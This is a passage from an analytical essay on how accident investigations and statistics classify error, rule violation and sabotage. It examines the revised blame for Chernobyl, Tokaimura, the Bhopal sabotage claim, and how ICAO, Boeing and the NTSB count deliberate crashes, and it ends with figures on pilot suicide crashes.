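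Specialists had known about this effect since late 1983, when they measured it while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and, according to a later Soviet commission, Unit 4 itself. That December, the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, which was responsible for the science behind the design, warned that the effect was extremely dangerous. The chief design engineer told RBMK plants in 1984 that he intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. He never imposed the limit, and nobody explained the danger to the operators.

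### Six charges against the crew

INSAG-1 relied on evidence that a Soviet delegation presented in Vienna in August 1986. It attributed the disaster to a "series of wilful violations of procedure" combined with features of the reactor. INSAG-7 revised six points from INSAG-1, drawing on newer Soviet work, especially a 1991 report by a commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, a nuclear engineer at the state safety regulator.

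| Point | Charge in 1986 | Later finding | Still a knowing breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling blocked | Crew violated procedure | Chief engineer could authorise this, and did | Disputed, because crew left it blocked for about 11 hours |
| Running below 700 MW | Crew broke a ban on sustained operation at that level | No such ban existed | Not of a rule, but crew knowingly departed from the test plan |
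| Fall to 30 MW | Operator failed to enter a "hold power" command | Cause unknown | No; the original charge was an error |
| Turbine trip blocked | Crew removed a safeguard that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power | No |
| Reactivity margin too low | Operator had a clear warning and carried on | Margin was too low, but operator probably did not know its value | Breach confirmed, but probably unknowing at the critical time |
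| Steam-drum protection disabled | Crew switched it off to keep the test going | Pressure change was allowed; water-level setting was wrong, but protection at a lower level still worked | Technical breach; no clear evidence of intent |

INSAG took the 700 MW limit from oral statements by Soviet experts in the week after the Vienna meeting. Nothing in the design, the regulations or the operating instructions ruled out sustained operation below that level. The Soviet authorities introduced the limit after the accident, so in its 1986 report INSAG accused the crew of breaking a rule that did not exist at the time.

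The crew departed from the test plan when they settled for 200 MW. INSAG-7 uses some of its harshest language for this decision, because the crew changed the test on the spot when they knew the reactor was not in the condition the plan assumed. Deputy chief engineer Anatoly Dyatlov, who wrote the plan, was in the control room that night. In a 1995 article for the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, he wrote that he had originally chosen 700 MW only because he expected to check the main safety valves first, which needed a lot of steam. He considered 200 MW enough for the turbine test. This explains why the change seemed harmless to him, but it does not answer INSAG-7's criticism that nobody analysed what the new conditions meant for the reactor.

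The turbine trip automatically shuts down the reactor when both turbines stop. INSAG-1 stated that the crew blocked the trip as the test began, and that the trip "would have saved the reactor". INSAG had called the blocking a key violation, but later found that it took place 40 minutes earlier, at 00:43, and that the crew had followed procedure. INSAG also noted that the trip might well have destroyed the reactor, since it would have sent the same defective rods into the same core. Leaving the trip active might therefore have changed only the time of the explosion.

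Blocking the emergency cooling system was an approved step in the test. The crew left it blocked through the long wait at half power. INSAG still criticised this because the delay was not part of the plan. Shteynberg's commission continued to class the complete disconnection as a violation of one instruction, but acknowledged that another instruction allowed the chief engineer to switch off the system's automatic start, which had the same effect. INSAG and the commission agreed that blocking the system did not affect how the accident began or developed.

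The steam drums separate steam from water. The crew lowered the drum pressure at which a protection system would stop the turbine, as the rules allowed. They also failed to change another setting, so the reactor would shut down only when the water in the drums fell to 1,100 millimetres below the reference level, instead of 600. That broke a procedure, but the commission found no note about it in the logs, and a crew that had just lost control of the power could have forgotten to change the setting.

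INSAG first attributed the fall to 30 MW to a failure to enter a command, which would make it a lapse, but the commission could not establish the cause. The commission also did not settle whether the crew were allowed to raise the power again, even though it thought that this fall and recovery were largely to blame for the scale of the disaster. The crew could raise the power after a partial reduction, but after a shutdown they would first have needed a margin of at least 30 rods. The procedures defined a short shutdown as a reduction of power "to zero" without specifying which kind of power. The neutron recorder showed zero for about five minutes, while the heat output stayed at about 30 MW, so the crew broke the rule only if "power" meant neutron power.

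### The reactivity margin

The most serious breach was the low reactivity margin, which Dyatlov eventually accepted had occurred. The rules required 26 to 30 rods in steady operation at full power, allowed the chief engineer to authorise fewer, and required a shutdown at 15. Dyatlov later put the margin that night at eight rods.

In 1986 INSAG believed that the operator had received a computer printout just before the test showing that he should shut the reactor down at once. INSAG-7 later concluded that he probably did not know the reactivity margin during the critical part of the test. The computer and instruments that determined the margin were about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. By that stage of the test, the calculation had also become unreliable. The reactor had no automatic protection that would shut it down if the margin fell too low.

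The operators also misunderstood what the limit was for. They thought it ensured they had enough rods to keep the power even across a very large core. They did not know that a low margin could make an emergency shutdown dangerous. The commission thought the operators might have treated the limit differently if the designers had told them about this danger.

On the morning before the accident, the reactor had already run for several hours with a recorded margin of 15 rods or less. The commission assumed that the staff had deliberately ignored the requirement to shut down. The computer's lowest figure was 13.2 rods, but an operator had noted in the log that the computer was leaving out 12 rods. Dyatlov therefore argued in a 1991 article for Nuclear Engineering International that the true margin was at least 15. The commission concluded that the morning breach did not affect the accident. A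 later breach during the night did affect it, but the operators probably committed that one without knowing it.

Besides the low margin, the blocked cooling system and the wrong water-level setting, the commission listed a fourth violation, excessive flow through some of the main pumps, which Dyatlov also conceded. The commission found that the pumps had kept working properly and that the extra flow had, if anything, hindered the surge. By its analysis, the low margin was therefore the only one of the four violations that helped cause the accident.

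### Who blamed the operators

Valery Legasov of the Kurchatov Institute headed the 28 specialists who presented the Soviet account in Vienna. Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) called their report "very frank" and noted that it heavily blamed the reactor staff. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Blame Rushed Testing at Chernobyl* (1986), an official summary accused the operators of ignoring both the rules and clear signs of trouble as they hurried to finish the test. The Soviet report also admitted weaknesses in the reactor's design, but an IAEA safety analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* thought the accident "certainly was human error".

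The delegation did not reveal that the control rods could add reactivity, and INSAG later acknowledged that its first report would have been different if it had known this. It also acknowledged that in 1986 it could not check whether the rules the operators had supposedly broken were appropriate. Dyatlov said more bluntly that the experts had accused people of violating documents that the experts themselves had never seen.

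The Kurchatov Institute had an interest in the matter because it shared responsibility for the design. In a later interview with Nuclear Engineering International, Shteynberg said that the institute had reviewed 13 possible scenarios in May and June 1986 and confirmed only one, in which the descending rods set off the surge and the positive void effect made it catastrophic. The institute then prepared Legasov's report. Shteynberg's account has some documentary support. His commission quoted a 1986 Kurchatov report stating that only an explanation involving the graphite sections of the rods was consistent with the data.

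Shteynberg did not know who had decided to present a different account abroad. He assumed that managers at the ministry responsible for the reactor's design had persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation. Michael Long, who interviewed him, added that Western nuclear experts had repeated the Soviet emphasis on human error while trying to reassure the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries.

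The operators could not easily respond to the accusations. The shift foreman and the engineer at the reactor controls died of radiation sickness within weeks. Dyatlov survived a severe dose and spent nearly four years in prison.

The people who challenged the official account also had interests. Dyatlov wanted to clear his name, and Shteynberg was a former chief engineer at Chernobyl. Their case is stronger where it rests on records. The commission obtained data from the plant computer and, after the design institutes refused to provide the plant's logs, got those from the criminal investigation. It found no rise in power before the operator pressed the button and nothing that required intervention. This contradicts the 1986 account, in which the operator was reacting to a power surge. Dyatlov also recalled that the crew pressed the button calmly because the work was finished, but the commission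 could not establish why they pressed it.

### What remained of the case

*The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), the IAEA's own summary, describes the revision as a shift of emphasis from the actions of the staff to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems. INSAG still called some of the operators' critical actions "most ill judged", and argued that having nearly all the rods fully withdrawn would have weakened the emergency protection even if the rods had been well designed. It also thought the crew had taken the disabling of safety systems too lightly, which it saw as a lack of "safety culture", a term it had coined in its first report.

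Dyatlov rejected most of this. He asked how operators were supposed to compensate for design errors that nobody had told them about. INSAG had suggested that the low margin made the reactor unstable, but he calculated that being seven rods below the limit added only about 0.14 percentage points to a void effect of 2.5 to 3 per cent. He argued that most of the danger was therefore present before the crew broke the rule. He also objected to INSAG calling the emergency shutdown a contributory factor, because he believed it had caused the explosion.

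The commission's findings support much of this. It noted that other types of reactor could safely run with their rods fully withdrawn, so the crew would not have learned of the danger from experience elsewhere. It also described how the same dangerous state could arise without any violation. If an automatic system reduced the power while the margin was 26 rods, the reactor could be running at 200 to 300 MW with a margin below 15 about an hour later. Shutting it down might then have had the same result.

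But Dyatlov went too far when he called the design the "sole reason" for the accident. The crew had withdrawn more control rods than the rules allowed, which made the defect far more dangerous. The commission thought the accident might not have happened if the crew had run the test at 700 MW as planned, though it cautioned that nobody had yet done the studies needed to confirm this.

INSAG also found the same lack of safety culture outside the control room, among the designers, managers and regulators, who had approved a reactor that fell short of Soviet safety standards and had failed to act on earlier warnings. At Leningrad in 1975, for example, operators had run an RBMK with a margin well below 15 rods before an accident that damaged its fuel. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, and the people running other RBMK plants did not learn the real causes.

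The commission also considered whether the Chernobyl staff were unusually reckless. Soviet psychologists had studied them before and after the accident and found them fairly typical of staff at nuclear plants. The commission put more weight on pay and penalties that encouraged staff to favour production over safety, and on a habit of reaching the assigned goal whatever the consequences. Reason's category of violation still fits the change to the test plan, but fits several other acts in the 1986 account much less well.

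### Tokaimura

A written procedure can itself break the rules, as happened at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan. On 30 September 1999, three workers were preparing a uranium solution for an experimental reactor. If enough enriched uranium collects in a compact shape, a chain reaction starts by itself. The process the regulator had licensed guarded against this by limiting each batch to 2.4 kilograms of uranium and mixing it in a tall, narrow column, from which neutrons escape easily.

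To save time, the plant's staff dissolved uranium powder in steel buckets instead of the approved equipment. In 1996 the operating company, JCO, wrote this practice into its own manual without the regulator's permission. On the day of the accident, the workers also skipped the narrow column because it was awkward to use, and poured the solution into a wide tank intended for a later stage of the process. Water in the tank's cooling jacket reflected neutrons back into the solution. When the workers poured in the seventh batch, bringing the total to about 16 kilograms of uranium, a chain reaction began. It continued for about 20 hours, and two of the three workers later died of radiation injuries.

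The company knowingly violated its licence by using buckets, but a worker who knew only the company's manual was following procedure when he used one. Even the manual did not provide for pouring the solution into the wide tank. The workers chose to do that themselves, though their team leader had reportedly checked the idea with a colleague qualified in nuclear fuel, who approved it.

The workers had little training in how a chain reaction starts, and probably saw the tank as a more convenient container. They meant to depart from the procedure, but did not understand the danger it protected them from. The Chernobyl operators had also broken a rule and misjudged the danger. In 2003 a Japanese court convicted six JCO employees of negligence, including the former head of the plant and the surviving worker.

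### The sabotage claim at Bhopal

The dispute about Bhopal is whether there was sabotage. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a storage tank at a pesticide plant in the Indian city and reacted with the highly toxic methyl isocyanate inside. The escaping gas killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide.

Indian investigators concluded that the water came from workers who were flushing pipes elsewhere in the plant that evening. The workers had not inserted a metal disc to seal off the section they were washing, and water could have passed through leaking valves and a long run of pipework into the tank. On this account, the disaster began when the workers omitted a precaution, perhaps through a lapse, a habitual shortcut or poor instructions.

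Union Carbide alleged that a disgruntled worker had deliberately connected a water hose to the tank. Ashok Kalelkar, a consultant who investigated for the company, set out the case in a 1988 conference paper. A supervisor had told investigators that on the morning after the release he found a pressure gauge missing from the tank and a hose lying nearby with water running from it. Removing the gauge would have left an opening for the hose. Kalelkar also cited altered logs and conflicting testimony as signs that other workers had discovered the water, tried to remove it and then covered this up.

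His other main argument was that the Indian explanation was physically implausible. The washing water would have had to travel more than 100 metres and climb to a higher pipe, but open drains along the way should have kept its pressure too low for it to climb. Investigators drilled into the pipework about two months later and found it dry.

Critics replied that the company had paid for the investigation while facing huge compensation claims, which a finding of sabotage might have reduced. Much of the testimony came from interviews long after the leak. The company never publicly named the worker, and no prosecutor charged anyone with sabotage. The missing gauge and running hose are weaker evidence than they seem, because the supervisor saw them only after a chaotic night in which people had used water to fight the leak.

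The physical argument deserves more weight because it does not depend on witnesses' memories. But even if it rules out the washing route, it does not show who added the water or why. Someone might have connected a hose to the wrong place by mistake. The Indian government also had its own interest, since it was suing Union Carbide on behalf of the victims. The company settled the civil case for $470 million in 1989, before any court had tried the sabotage claim. In 2010, a court in Bhopal convicted seven Indian former managers and staff of causing death by negligence.

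Union Carbide believed that the worker wanted to spoil a batch of the chemical, and did not claim that he meant to kill anyone. That would still be sabotage, because he intended damage, but it would be very different from the Germanwings co-pilot's act. Sabotage would explain how the water entered the tank, but the number of deaths also depended on other people's choices. The plant's refrigeration system, which could have slowed the reaction, was switched off, and the flare meant to burn escaping gas was out of service.

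### How a later finding changes the record

An analyst using INSAG-1 to classify the six disputed points at Chernobyl would record five violations and one error. Using INSAG-7, the same analyst would find only one rule whose breach clearly mattered, and would have good reason to doubt that the operators knew they were breaking it. Running the test at 200 MW would still count as a violation, because the crew knowingly abandoned the plan. A database with a single yes-or-no field for "deliberate violation" would therefore contain "yes" under both reports, even though most of the evidence for that answer had changed.

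The classification of Bhopal depends on which account the analyst accepts. The company says the disaster was sabotage, while the Indian account attributes it to an error or a violation in a neglected plant. Classifying the cause as undetermined would be more honest, but it would exclude one of the deadliest industrial accidents on record from any count of sabotage.

The bias can also favour operators. A company may blame its workers to protect a design or limit what it owes, while the workers, their families or their unions may prefer to blame a technical fault, as the pilots' federation does in the Air India case. An analyst can reduce this bias by asking for the text of the rule in force on the day of the accident and for evidence of what the operator could see and had learned. INSAG had neither for the reactivity margin when it called the crew's violations wilful in 1986.

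## How official accident statistics treat intent

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2016) omits the Germanwings 9525 crash, which killed 150 people in the Alps on 24 March 2015. Investigators established what happened, but Boeing excluded the crash because of a rule about intent. The summary does list an Air Canada flight that hit power lines on 29 March 2015 without killing anyone. Other organisations have different rules about intent.

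### The international definition of an accident

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) defines an accident in Annex 13 to the treaty that governs civil aviation. The definition covers events between the moment anyone boards an aircraft intending to fly and the moment everyone has got off. Such an event is an accident if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Someone dies or suffers serious injury from being in the aircraft, touching it or standing in its jet blast.
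- The aircraft suffers damage that would normally require major repair.
- The aircraft is missing or completely inaccessible.

The condition about injuries excludes those that are "self-inflicted or inflicted by other persons", but the conditions about damaged and missing aircraft have no such exception.

ICAO's definition of an accident excludes only some intentional acts. A passenger stabbing another passenger is not an accident if the aircraft is undamaged. If a pilot deliberately flies into a mountain, the definition may exclude the deaths, but the damage to the aircraft still makes the crash an accident. The BEA therefore investigated the Germanwings crash as an accident.

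Boeing, too, reads ICAO's definition as one that does not exclude sabotage, hijacking, terrorism or military action. It describes its own definition as generally consistent with ICAO's, but lists its exclusion of these events as one of the differences. The American definition, which Boeing also reprints, has no exception for deliberate injuries.

### The "security related" category

ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) is a manual for people who enter events in safety databases. They assign each event one or more categories, which are codes for what happened, such as a bird strike or a runway excursion. The "security related" category covers "Criminal/Security acts which result in accidents or incidents", including hijacking, aircraft theft, sabotage, suicide and acts of war. According to a usage note, such acts can lead to accidents as Annex 13 defines them, but some organisations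 do not consider them accidents.

Intent alone can change how an accident is classified. The Germanwings A320 hit the ground while its autopilot was working normally, which would otherwise make the crash a clear case of "controlled flight into or toward terrain". ICAO tells coders not to use that category when someone deliberately flies a manned aircraft into terrain, and to put all suicides under "security related".

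The category of security-related events covers much more than sabotage by operators. It includes pilot murder-suicides, but also passengers' bombs, missiles and stolen aeroplanes, so an analyst cannot use the total as a count of pilots who crashed on purpose.

Mental illness makes the coding harder. ICAO has a separate medical category for crew members too ill to do their jobs, but injuries from intentional acts belong under "security related". A coder would have to decide which description fits the 1982 Japan Airlines crash, in which a captain with schizophrenia pushed the control column forward. The manual allows both codes for one event, but someone who searches the database under only one may still miss the crash.

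### Boeing's exclusions

Boeing's accident summary, published every year since 1969, covers Western-built commercial jets that weigh more than 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes). The 2026 edition, which runs through 2025, excludes hostile action and injuries that people inflict on themselves or each other. It does not mention pilots who crash on purpose, but the absence of the Germanwings crash shows that Boeing excludes these cases too.

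Some older editions were more explicit. Boeing's 2001 edition stated that sabotage, hijacking, terrorism and military action "are not considered accidents" and listed no cases. After the attacks of 11 September, Boeing's 2002 edition added a list of "hostile actions", which it defined as premeditated, overt acts "originating from terrorism, sabotage or suicide". The ten aircraft listed for 2001 were six AirLanka aircraft lost to military action on the ground in Colombo and the four airliners hijacked on 11 September. Boeing gave 265 deaths aboard these aircraft, compared with 399 aboard in the events it counted as accidents that year.

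Boeing's 2003 edition listed one hostile action for 2002, the loss of a China Northern MD-82 near Dalian with 112 people aboard. The entry noted that Chinese authorities were investigating a possible crime, so Boeing had removed the crash from its accident statistics on suspicion.

These two editions also charted the number of hostile actions each year and their rate per million departures, which showed roughly how much the exclusions mattered. That rate was still a poor guide to sabotage by operators, since none of the eleven aircraft listed for 2001 and 2002 was deliberately destroyed by its own crew.

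Boeing's 2005 edition dropped the word "suicide" from its definition of hostile action, although another page still excluded deaths from suicide. It recorded no hostile actions for 2004. Suicide bombers destroyed two Russian airliners that August, but both were Tupolevs, and Boeing does not cover Soviet-built aircraft. The 2016 and 2026 editions no longer list the hostile acts they exclude, so readers have to find them elsewhere.

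### Crashes with no official cause

Boeing's current rules also exclude crashes whose cause is missing, unknown or undetermined, until official investigators determine otherwise. This rule is fairly new. The 2016 edition does not include undetermined causes in its list of exclusions, which it describes as complete. That edition also counted a missing aircraft as an accident, so Malaysia Airlines 370 would have qualified on that basis alone.

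Boeing takes its accident categories from an ICAO study group that meets every year to classify recent accidents. The group had coded Air India 171 as "unknown or undetermined" when Boeing prepared the 2026 edition of its accident statistics. Boeing's total of 67 deaths aboard for 2025 therefore excludes the 241 people who died aboard the Air India flight. A note under the accident list explains the omission, but someone who copies only the total will not see it.

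A crash excluded from the statistics can also be added later. EgyptAir 804, an Airbus A320, fell into the Mediterranean in 2016 with 66 people aboard. Egyptian officials said they had found traces of explosives, while the BEA considered a fire more likely. ICAO's group recently changed the crash's code from "unknown or undetermined" to "fire", and Boeing has added the crash to its count, about a decade after it happened. If the group had accepted the explosives theory, the crash would have remained excluded as sabotage.

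The effect was most striking in 2022. Boeing's 2023 edition counted 25 accidents for that year, with five deaths on the ground and none aboard. *Declining Accident Rates* (Werfelman, 2023), written for the Flight Safety Foundation, also reported no deaths aboard. Yet 132 people had died that March on China Eastern 5735, a Boeing 737-800 within the summary's scope. The crash was probably omitted under the rule about undetermined causes, since the Chinese authorities have published no cause. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, included the crash and counted 12 fatal airline accidents and 229 deaths in 2022. Its totals are higher partly because it also counts propeller aircraft.

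Boeing's 2026 edition gives 1,115 deaths aboard for the ten years from 2016 to 2025. That total excludes the 132 people who died aboard China Eastern 5735 and the 241 who died aboard Air India 171. Including them would raise it by about a third, to 1,488.

Leaving out undetermined cases is reasonable for ranking known causes, but it removes deliberate crashes more readily than most other kinds, because a pilot who intends to crash may disable the recorders or leave little else to explain what he did. SilkAir 185 is an example, if the NTSB was right that the crash was deliberate. An analyst cannot correct for this by treating every undetermined crash as deliberate, as the new code for EgyptAir 804 shows.

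### Counts and rates in American statistics

The NTSB's annual tables for US airlines, in its *Aviation Statistical Reports*, include illegal acts such as suicide, sabotage and terrorism in the counts of accidents and deaths but exclude them from the accident rates. An asterisk marks the affected years, which are 1994 and 2001 in the table for 1992 to 2011.

For 2001 the table lists 46 accidents, six of them fatal, and about 10.95 million departures. Six fatal accidents would give a rate of 0.055 per 100,000 departures, but the printed rate is 0.018, which corresponds to two fatal accidents. The NTSB therefore excluded the four hijacked airliners when it calculated the fatal accident rate, which reduced the rate by two thirds.

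The 1994 case is closer to sabotage by an operator. The printed rates match 22 accidents, not the 23 in the count, and the number of fatal accidents is unchanged, so the NTSB must have excluded one nonfatal accident from the rates. This was almost certainly FedEx flight 705. An off-duty FedEx flight engineer travelling on the aircraft attacked its crew with hammers. Prosecutors argued that he meant to crash it and make the crash look like an accident so that his family could collect on his life insurance. The injured crew overpowered him and landed. If he had crashed the aircraft and investigators had judged it an accident, the crash would have stayed in the accident rate.

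NTSB's table for general aviation, which mostly covers private and business flying, has more such cases and gives the number for each year. In 1995 there were 2,055 accidents in an estimated 24,906,000 flight hours. The NTSB classed ten of them, six of which were fatal, as "suicide, sabotage and stolen/unauthorized aircraft cases". The calculation runs as follows:

| 1995, US general aviation | All accidents | Fatal accidents |
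|---|---|---|
| Count in the table | 2,055 | 412 |
| Cases removed from the rate | 10 | 6 |
| Accidents left | 2,045 | 406 |
| Printed rate per 100,000 hours | 8.21 | 1.63 |
| Rate with the removed cases put back | 8.25 | 1.65 |

Removing these cases hardly changes the overall rate. From 1992 to 2011, the NTSB removed 75 of 35,246 accidents, including 42 of the 6,762 fatal ones (about 0.6 per cent). The table shows more removals in 1995 than in any other year. A flying school assessing the danger of private flying can ignore the removals, but the removed cases are the only ones in the table relevant to someone studying deliberate crashes.

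Even those cases include both intended and unintended crashes. A thief who crashes a stolen aeroplane because he cannot fly it has committed a crime, but he did not mean to crash. The heading may also explain why the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics gives four excluded general aviation cases for 1995, while the NTSB gives ten. If the Bureau counted only suicide and sabotage, the other six could be stolen or unauthorised aircraft. The NTSB could also have reclassified some accidents after the Bureau compiled its figure. The yearly totals are compatible with both explanations, and only a list of the individual cases would show which is correct.

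### The same crashes in different sources

The three older crashes show how much depends on the wording of the official finding.

| Flight | Official position | ICAO category | Boeing's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germanwings 9525 (2015) | Deliberate act by the co-pilot | Security related, by the rule on suicides | Excluded |
| EgyptAir 990 (1999) | Co-pilot's inputs, reason undetermined | Depends on whether coders infer suicide | Apparently excluded |
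| SilkAir 185 (1997) | Undetermined | Undetermined, if coders follow Indonesia's finding | Excluded under the 2026 rules if coded as undetermined |
| EgyptAir 804 (2016) | Egypt suspected explosives; BEA thought fire likelier | Changed from undetermined to fire | Counted since the change |
| China Eastern 5735 (2022) | No final report | Presumably undetermined | Missing |
| Air India 171 (2025) | No final report by April 2026 | Undetermined | Excluded for now |

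Boeing's tables do not name EgyptAir 990, but readers can infer how Boeing classified it from the totals. The 2026 edition gives three Boeing 767s destroyed in fatal accidents since the type entered service. The losses of a Lauda Air aircraft in 1991, an Air China aircraft in 2002 and an Atlas Air freighter in 2019 account for all three, so Boeing has apparently excluded EgyptAir 990 as a deliberate or undetermined crash. The same method does not work for SilkAir 185, because airlines have lost too many 737s of that generation.

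The NTSB's airline table covers only American carriers and so includes none of these flights. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, left Germanwings 9525 and the suspected bombing of a Russian airliner over Egypt out of its 2015 accident figures, and mentioned both separately as unlawful interference. The Aviation Safety Network labels such crashes but keeps them in its database, including LAM 470. This is the most convenient arrangement for analysts, who can include or exclude these crashes as needed.

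### Where violations appear

Accident statistics usually include violations, but make them hard to find. ICAO's categories mostly describe what happened to the aircraft, and none is for rule-breaking. For example, "navigation errors" includes departures from a controller's clearance or a published procedure, whether the pilot misread the chart or ignored it. "Low altitude operations" covers both pilots who show off near the ground and search-and-rescue crews who have to fly low. A coder could use a separate human factors scheme, developed by the same team as the categories, to record more about why the crew acted as they did.

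Boeing's chart of fatal accidents creates another difficulty by placing each accident under a single main category. The chart for 2016 to 2025 lists the November 2016 crash of a LaMia charter flight near Medellín, which killed 71 people aboard, as "fuel related". The plane, which was carrying a Brazilian football team, ran out of fuel. Colombian investigators found that the airline had planned the flight without the required fuel reserves. The category describes why the engines stopped, but a reader could easily assume the cause was a leak or a miscalculation.

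Older editions of Boeing's accident statistics included a chart of primary causes. According to the 2003 edition, investigators established a cause for 139 of the jets destroyed in accidents from 1993 to 2002, and blamed the flight crew for 93, or 67 per cent. That figure combines slips, lapses, mistakes and violations, but excludes sabotage because Boeing had already removed hostile actions. It therefore does not show how often crews knowingly broke rules, and only sets an upper limit on how often investigators considered a crew violation the main cause.

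### Industrial databases

Databases of industrial accidents vary more, partly because they serve different purposes. The European Union's eMARS collects reports of major accidents at sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. Its reporting form has separate headings for operator error, wilful disobedience and malicious intervention, which correspond closely to error, violation and sabotage. An analyst can therefore count each kind without reading every report. The counts still depend on what national authorities knew when they filled in the form, and Chernobyl and Bhopal show how unreliable that knowledge can be.

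The French environment ministry's ARIA database also records malicious acts, such as a July 2015 attack in which someone used explosive devices to set fire to two fuel tanks at Berre-l'Étang, near Marseille. ARIA covers many small incidents as well as disasters, so the share of malicious acts among all its records would be based on a very different set of events from the major accidents in eMARS.

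The US Chemical Safety Board investigates accidental releases of hazardous substances, which American law defines as "unanticipated" emissions from a fixed site. This wording leaves unclear whether sabotage counts, because a worker who opens a valve on purpose anticipates the emission but his employer does not. In practice, law enforcement handles suspected crimes. The Board also investigates only a small fraction of releases. Its reports are valuable as case studies, but dividing their number by plant-years would not give a reliable base rate.

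Nuclear authorities rate events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs up to level 7, the rating for Chernobyl. Under the IAEA's manual for the scale, authorities can raise a rating by a level if staff break an operating limit or a procedure without approval, because the breach suggests a poor safety culture. But the manual says the scale is not meant for security events or malicious acts. In August 2014, for example, someone drained the lubricating oil from a turbine at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium, which put the plant out of action for months. Investigators treated this as sabotage, probably by an insider. The scale is therefore a poor source for researchers looking for cases of deliberate damage by nuclear workers.

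### Reasons for excluding deliberate acts

The usual reason for excluding deliberate acts is that accident statistics are meant to guide prevention. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, an American group of officials and industry leaders, uses accident categories to set priorities and check whether earlier safety measures have worked. Better runway lighting and stall training do not prevent hijackings, and one large attack could hide a real improvement in landing safety that year. Boeing gives a similar reason for excluding undetermined cases, which cannot help anyone decide which known hazard to reduce. The argument is weaker for deliberate crashes by pilots, because aviation authorities might prevent some of them through cockpit procedures and medical checks.

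Jurisdiction also affects how these cases are counted, because a suspected crime brings in police and prosecutors, who may keep evidence confidential. In the United States, the FBI takes over from the NTSB as lead investigator if the Attorney General concludes that an intentional crime may have caused a crash. When another agency is responsible for a case, the safety agency naturally tends to leave it to that agency's statistics.

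Classification can also affect who pays for a crash, because airlines' ordinary aircraft insurance usually excludes hijacking and sabotage, which they cover under a separate war-risks policy. Boeing has a commercial interest as well, since its summary compares accident rates for its own aircraft and its competitors'. It has a fair case for excluding deliberate crashes from that comparison, because the Germanwings crash reveals very little about whether an A320 is safer than a 737. The exclusion also benefited Airbus in that case. Still, manufacturers gain from a lower published rate, and a rate suited to comparing aircraft may not suit other purposes.

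### What this means for borrowed rates

Boeing's fatal accident rate excludes sabotage but includes crashes involving violations, such as LaMia's. Someone who uses it as a base rate can add an allowance for sabotage, but adding one for violations would count those crashes twice.

The NTSB's published accident rate excludes illegal acts. Dividing its total accident count by the amount of flying gives a rate that includes them, but this combines sabotage by operators with hijackings and stolen aircraft. To isolate sabotage by operators, an analyst has to review individual cases and decide how to treat crashes such as SilkAir 185, which has no official cause.

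## Counts and rates of deliberate crashes by pilots

No official table lists deliberate crashes by pilots separately, so researchers have counted them by going through accident files. In the United States, these crashes are roughly one in 300 fatal aviation accidents. In most of them, a man alone in a small aircraft killed only himself. Airline pilots have probably crashed on purpose with passengers aboard about half a dozen times in 40 years.

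### American and European case series

The most widely repeated figure comes from Vuorio, Laukkala and colleagues (2014). In *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides*, they found 24 suicides among 7,244 fatal accidents in the United States from 1993 to 2012, or 0.33 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.49 per cent).

The 24 cases match the combined total of two counts by researchers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. *Aeromedical Aspects of Findings From Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the United States* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2006) found 16 suicides from 1993 to 2002, and *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the United States, 2003-2012* (Lewis, Forster and colleagues, 2014) found eight in the next decade. Both studies included a crash only if the NTSB had named suicide as its cause, which the agency does only with substantial evidence,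 such as a note, a witness or earlier talk of suicide.

The sources list the same eight suicides from 2003 to 2012 but give different numbers of fatal accidents for that period. Lewis and colleagues used 2,758, while the 20-year total of 7,244 implies 3,596. Using the smaller number would raise the 20-year share from 0.33 to 0.37 per cent, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about which crashes were suicides.

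Timothy Ungs studied pilot suicides in American general aviation from 1979 to 1989, and Anthony Cullen did the same for Britain from 1970 to 1996. Both men reported possible suicides as well as confirmed ones. AVweb's *To Die For* summarises their papers. *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* (Laukkala, Vuorio and colleagues, 2018) compared the years before and after the crash in March 2015.

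| Series | Place and period | Suicides among fatal accidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungs, confirmed only | US, 1979–1989 | 10 of 5,929 | 0.17% |
| Ungs, with possible cases | US, 1979–1989 | 30 of 5,929 | 0.51% |
| Johnson and colleagues | US, 1993–2002 | 16 of 3,648 | 0.44% |
| Lewis and colleagues | US, 2003–2012 | 8 of 2,758 | 0.29% |
| Laukkala and colleagues | US, five years to March 2015 | 6 of 1,292 | 0.46% |
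| Laukkala and colleagues | US, two years from March 2015 | 3 of 454 | 0.66% |
| Cullen, definite only | UK, 1970–1996 | 3 of 415 | 0.72% |
| Cullen, with possible cases | UK, 1970–1996 | 10 of 415 | 2.4% |

The British share is between four and five times the American one. Mortimer (2004) put the difference at about 40 times, but he had written the American percentages as rates per thousand. Much of the remaining difference may be due to chance, because three definite cases in 415 are compatible with a true share of about 0.15 to 2.1 per cent.

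For *Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft* (2016), Kenedi and colleagues searched medical journals, accident databases and press reports up to April 2015 for cases worldwide, excluding organised terrorism and military missions. They found 65 pilots who killed only themselves and 13 crashes that they classed as murder-suicides by pilots.

By this count, 17 per cent of the pilots killed others or tried to. That share is probably too high for pilot suicides in general, since a crash that kills other people is much more likely to reach the international press than one that kills only the pilot. The classification also required judgement. In 2002 a 15-year-old student pilot flew a Cessna into an office building in Florida, killing only himself. Kenedi and colleagues counted this as an attempted murder-suicide because he could have expected to kill people inside, while the FAA's researchers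 counted it as a suicide.

### Lone pilots in small aircraft

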